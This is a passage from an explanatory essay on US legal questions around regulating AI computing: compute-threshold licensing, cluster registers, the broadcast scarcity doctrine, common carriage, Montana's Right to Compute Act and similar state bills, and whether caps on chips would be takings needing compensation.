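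Rules like this one use training computation only as a threshold. A developer needs about 69 million H100-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $190 million at the October 2026 rent. Any number of developers can cross the threshold without leaving less room for others. It is a rough way to find the models worth inspecting, and it is going out of date as algorithms improve. The July text fixed part of this problem by covering every developer that had ever crossed the threshold, but it would still miss a company that had always stayed below it.

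Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a pause on all development of more powerful AI. This would prohibit the work, so developers could not apply for a licence to do it. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then. Without waiting for Congress, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

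### Registers of large clusters

The three main bills regulate models and their developers, so a company wouldn't need a licence just to own a large cluster of chips. Earlier American proposals did cover clusters. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government the location and computing power of any cluster in one data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had links faster than 100 gigabits a second between machines. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many if officials counted the faster 8-bit operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

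California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The rule would have required operators of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second to check the identity of any customer renting enough capacity to train a large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the bill, which covered both developers and suppliers of computing capacity, with later state laws, which place duties only on developers. Four senators also proposed federal oversight of hardware in 2024, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

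Registering clusters doesn't limit their number, so it is much more like registering a car than licensing a television station. A register would help a government enforce a safety licence by showing where somebody could train a model without approval. It would also identify the owners, which the government would need to know to impose a cap later. This is one reason people who oppose caps also oppose registers.

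### How the courts built the scarcity doctrine

Under the scarcity doctrine, broadcasters can have public duties that newspapers don't, because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one. If a shortage of chips had the same legal effect, Congress might be able to impose similar duties on the owners of computing capacity.

The Supreme Court set out the first half of the doctrine in *NBC v. United States* (1943). The FCC had refused to license radio stations whose contracts gave the national networks too much control, for instance by barring a station from carrying another network's programmes. NBC argued that the FCC could only prevent interference, and that using licences to change how stations did business violated free speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered in three steps:

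1. Radio "inherently is not available to all", because too many stations would drown one another out.
2. The government must therefore turn some applicants away, and Congress told it to choose according to the public interest.
3. An applicant who loses on valid public-interest grounds hasn't lost any right to free speech, since nobody had a right to the frequency.

*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) extended this to what stations put on the air. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast the preacher Billy James Hargis attacking the journalist Fred Cook. The FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to cover public issues and present both sides, so the agency ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply.

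The Court upheld the order unanimously. It reasoned that the government could have split each frequency among many people, giving each a few hours a week, and that because the government had instead given the whole frequency to one station, it could require that station to let others speak. The Court accepted that established stations would keep an advantage even if new channels opened up, but called that advantage "the fruit of a preferred position conferred by the Government." The duty to share depended on both a physical limit and a government grant.

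### Newspapers, cable and the internet

Five years later, the Court refused to apply the same reasoning to newspapers. A Florida law gave political candidates the right to reply in newspapers that attacked them, and Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space in the *Miami Herald*. His lawyers argued that most cities had only one newspaper and that starting another was too expensive. The Court took the point about concentration seriously but unanimously struck down the law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), so even the only newspaper in a town did not have the duties of a broadcaster.

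Critics have also attacked the scarcity doctrine as applied to broadcasting. Coase had already objected that nearly everything with a price is scarce. In 1986 Judge Robert Bork made the same point about newsprint and ink, though as an appeals court judge he had to follow *Red Lion*. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, partly because the number of stations had grown so much. The Supreme Court has left *Red Lion* in place for broadcasting but has declined to extend it.

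Cable television tested the doctrine because each cable company usually had a local monopoly and needed a city's permission to lay its wires. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court said that *Red Lion* depended on "the special physical characteristics of broadcast transmission", not on the economics of the market. Cable had room for many channels, so the doctrine didn't apply. The Court reasoned similarly about the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), when it struck down limits on indecent material online.

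The cable companies still lost in 1997, when the Court voted five to four to uphold Congress's requirement that they carry local television stations. The Court applied a less strict test than the one for censorship because the rule didn't depend on what the stations said. It also pointed out that a cable company controlled the only wire into most subscribers' homes and could silence a competitor by refusing to carry it.

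### Could a chip shortage justify the same duties?

The case for extending the scarcity doctrine to computing begins with concentrated ownership. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and several of them compete with the AI developers who rent from them. A developer who can't get chips can't train a large model, just as a speaker without a frequency couldn't broadcast. The effect on the developer is the same whether the cause is physics or a shortage of memory. In *Red Lion*, the Court also gave weight to the commercial advantages of established stations, so its reasoning did not rest only on the physical limits of the spectrum.

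But in *Red Lion*, the Court traced those advantages to a government grant, and most chip owners bought their chips from a manufacturer. Chips don't interfere with one another, and their supply keeps growing. The newspaper in *Tornillo* won even though its market also had a single seller and very high costs of entry. Some chip owners do have tax breaks or cheap power, but the Court didn't treat cable companies as broadcasters even though they had cities' permission to use the streets. An American court would therefore be very unlikely to accept a chip shortage as a new kind of spectrum scarcity.

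Governments wouldn't need the scarcity doctrine to impose most duties on computing companies, because its purpose is to overcome free-speech objections. A rule that a cloud company must sell to universities on the same terms as to banks has little to do with speech, and Congress can regulate interstate business without proving that anything is scarce. A rule about what a chatbot must tell people would face a serious free-speech objection, which a chip shortage wouldn't overcome.

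Safety licences could also be challenged on free speech grounds. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the code of encryption programs can count as speech, so a developer might argue that requiring approval to publish a model is like requiring approval to publish a book. The government's best reply is that it is testing what the model can do, not what the developer wants to say. A bill would be easier to defend if it gave the regulator a short deadline and let the developer appeal to a court, safeguards the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965.

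Older laws on monopoly are a better basis for duties to share. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Court let Illinois cap what Chicago's grain warehouses charged, because nine firms controlled the warehouses and almost all the region's grain passed through them. Congress later treated railways as common carriers, which must serve every customer on reasonable terms, and it could do the same to cloud companies. Competition authorities can also act against a company that uses its control of chips to destroy a rival, though courts are now reluctant to make companies deal with competitors.

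Common carriage would stop unfair treatment but wouldn't produce more chips. When American railways ran short of coal wagons, they shared them out according to how much each mine could produce, and in 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a federal regulator's power over how they did it. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 GPUs and three customers ask for 600, 900 and 1,500. If it scales every request down by the same proportion, they get 200, 300 and 500. A customer who needs 900 linked chips to train a model may have no use for 300. All three customers will also exaggerate their needs next time. For chips, a published queue or an auction with package bids would probably work better.

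If a government provides something scarce, it can attach conditions without a new doctrine. It can require a company that leases an Air Force base for a data centre to reserve some capacity for researchers, much as Singapore can turn an applicant's promises into licence conditions. The company can refuse the deal and build elsewhere, so the condition is easier to justify than a duty on everyone who owns chips.

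### Montana's right to compute

Montana takes the opposite approach. Its Right to Compute Act, SB 212, became law in April 2025. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* describes it as the first such law in any state. The act protects people's ability to privately own computational resources, including hardware, software and networks, and to use them for lawful purposes. It therefore covers both laptops and data centres.

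A state or local government in Montana can restrict that ability only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts call this strict scrutiny, and American laws often fail it. They usually uphold ordinary business regulation as long as legislators could have had a sensible reason for it. The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

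- having operators of critical infrastructure adopt a risk policy for any AI that controls it;
- dealing with deception and fraud;
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes;
- preventing nuisances from data centres, such as noise.

The act itself also requires the first example. An operator that lets AI control a power station, for instance, must write a policy that takes account of recognised risk standards.

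If Montana capped the number of AI chips in the state to prevent a catastrophe, a court would probably accept the purpose as compelling. But the cap would have trouble meeting the second part of the test, because it would restrict hospitals and film studios as well as developers of dangerous models. A safety licence for the dangerous models alone would be less restrictive. A cap meant mainly to raise revenue would almost certainly fail.

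The phrase "lawful purposes" could make the protection weaker than it looks. A state that banned unlicensed training could argue that the ban made such training unlawful and therefore unprotected. Judges would probably apply the test to the ban as well, because accepting the state's argument would leave the act protecting very little.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, promotes similar laws elsewhere and approves of making the government justify a restriction before it takes effect. This requirement is reasonable for ordinary computing but less so for new AI models, because the companies that build them have most of the evidence about what the models can do, and a government may need inspections to get any of it.

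Other states have been slow to follow. The New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows that a New Hampshire bill, HB 1124, based the right to compute on the state constitution's guarantees of property, free expression and privacy. NetChoice, a technology trade association, supported the bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) and said it would still allow restrictions to prevent fraud. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that the bill went to interim study after a Senate vote in May and did not become law.

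New Hampshire's House had rejected a stronger measure in January. LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026) describes it as a constitutional amendment under which the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed." The amendment would have bound later legislatures, whereas Montana's legislature can repeal its act.

In Ohio, H.B. 392 had reached a House committee by March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. It will lapse if legislators don't pass it by the end of 2026. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, supported the bill but asked legislators to define a compelling interest more clearly, as Montana does. Without a definition, judges would have to decide case by case which purposes were important enough.

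None of these state laws could stop a federal cap, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. The state laws mainly affect states and towns, which make many of the rules for data centres.

### Why a cap on chips could be a taking

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The government takes no property when a spectrum licence expires, because Congress did not mean to give licence holders a property right, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1940. The carrier still owns its masts but no longer has the right to transmit from them. Ownership of a chip, unlike a spectrum licence, does not expire.

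The strength of the chip owner's claim would depend on how the government limits computing. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips worth $20,000 each, or $200 million in all.

| Government action | Company's loss | Claim for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 1,000 of the chips | $20 million | Very strong |
| Makes it lend 1,000 chips to other users for free | The rent on 1,000 chips | Fairly strong |
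| Lets it run only 9,000 chips | Up to $20 million | Weak |
| Lets it run none | Up to $200 million | Uncertain |
| Stops it from buying more | Nothing on the chips it has | Very weak |

The first and third actions can cost the company the same amount, but courts treat them differently. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Court ruled that the government had to pay for the raisins, even though a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much. It said the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends." A government that wants less computing would therefore do better to limit use than to confiscate chips.

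Requiring the company to lend out its chips falls between the two. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day. A cloud company that already rents to the public has a weaker takings claim than a farm that doesn't admit visitors. If the users pay a fair rent, the rule looks like common carriage and little of the claim remains.

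When the government limits how property can be used, courts weigh how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing and what kind of action the government took. Under this test, from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), owners often lose their cases even when the financial loss is large. Claims over movable goods are even harder to win than claims over land. The Supreme Court suggested in 1992 that owners of goods should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by people who had bought rapid-fire gun accessories before Maryland banned them.

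Governments also have a strong defence when a use is dangerous. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court refused compensation to a man whose brewery lost most of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. A safety licence fits this precedent well, because the government would be stopping a particular model it had found dangerous. A cap, however, would forbid one company to run a chip while letting another run an identical one, and the first company could argue that its chip did no more harm than the other.

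The closest precedent for a cap on computing may be a 1942 wartime order that closed gold mines the government considered unnecessary, so that miners and equipment could move to more useful work. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. A government could cite that case to defend an emergency cap on computing, but it would have a harder time using it to defend a permanent cap in peacetime.

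Temporary limits hurt chip owners more than landowners. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the price of equivalent new hardware will fall by just over half in 32 months. After a ban of that length, a chip owner's machine would be worth about half as much, unless a shortage had kept prices up.

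Because chips age so quickly, the government could avoid most claims for compensation simply by announcing a cap four years ahead. By the time it took effect, owners would have bought most of the chips in the largest clusters knowing about the limit, so they could hardly complain that it had upset their expectations. But companies would also have four years to buy as many chips as they could, so advance notice would be a poor choice if the government thought the danger was only two years away. It might then have to apply the cap at once and pay compensation.
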